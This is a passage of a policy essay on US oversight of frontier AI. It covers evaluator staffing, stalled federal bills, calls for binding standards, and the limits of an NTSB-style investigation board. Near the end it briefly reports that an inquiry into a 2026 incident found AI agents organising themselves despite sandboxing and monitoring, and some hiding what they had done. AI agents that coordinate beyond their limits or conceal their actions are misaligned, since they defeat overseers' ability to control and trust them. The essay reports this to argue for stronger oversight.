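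The government already handles secrets of this kind from banks, weapons makers and nuclear plants. It can also let an evaluator see everything and publish the findings with the design details removed and each redaction marked. Encrypted testing like AVERI's trial with Google might allow some checks without either side handing over its material.

Finding qualified staff may be harder. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one proposed framework's check on new models would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The framework assumed a new industry of private assessors. The institute suggests that a government team could be quicker to set up and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

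A rough calculation supports the institute. Five developers that each released four major models a year would need 20 reviews. If each review took six people four weeks, the work would total 480 person-weeks, or about ten full-time jobs, which is few even for a small agency. But the releases would not arrive evenly, and qualified reviewers can earn far more at the companies they would examine. Splitting these reviewers among a dozen competing audit firms would make the shortage worse.

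### Slow laws and binding standards

None of the federal bills had become law by 4 December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate Senate bill in September. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

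Congress has shown some signs of progress on AI oversight. FRONTIER went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators would start work around July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. An agency needs time to hire people and write tests, but a duty to preserve records and report incidents needs little preparation and could begin within weeks.

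Other critics think investigations and audits are the wrong place to start. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards that the government sets and enforces, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The groups argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

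There is a good case against modeling AI oversight on the NTSB alone. An accident board learns from accidents after they happen, and some AI accidents might be too large to learn from. The board also depends on a regulator to turn its recommendations into rules, and the FAA did not act in time on those about the DC-10's cargo door.

But standards also need evidence. Before the summer of 2026, a government setting rules for testing AI agents might well have required a sandbox and a monitoring system, and OpenAI had both. Only an inquiry into an actual failure revealed how many agents could organise themselves and that some would hide what they had done. Congress could set basic standards now and require the regulator to answer an investigation board's recommendations by a deadline, so that each inquiry could lead to changes in the rules.
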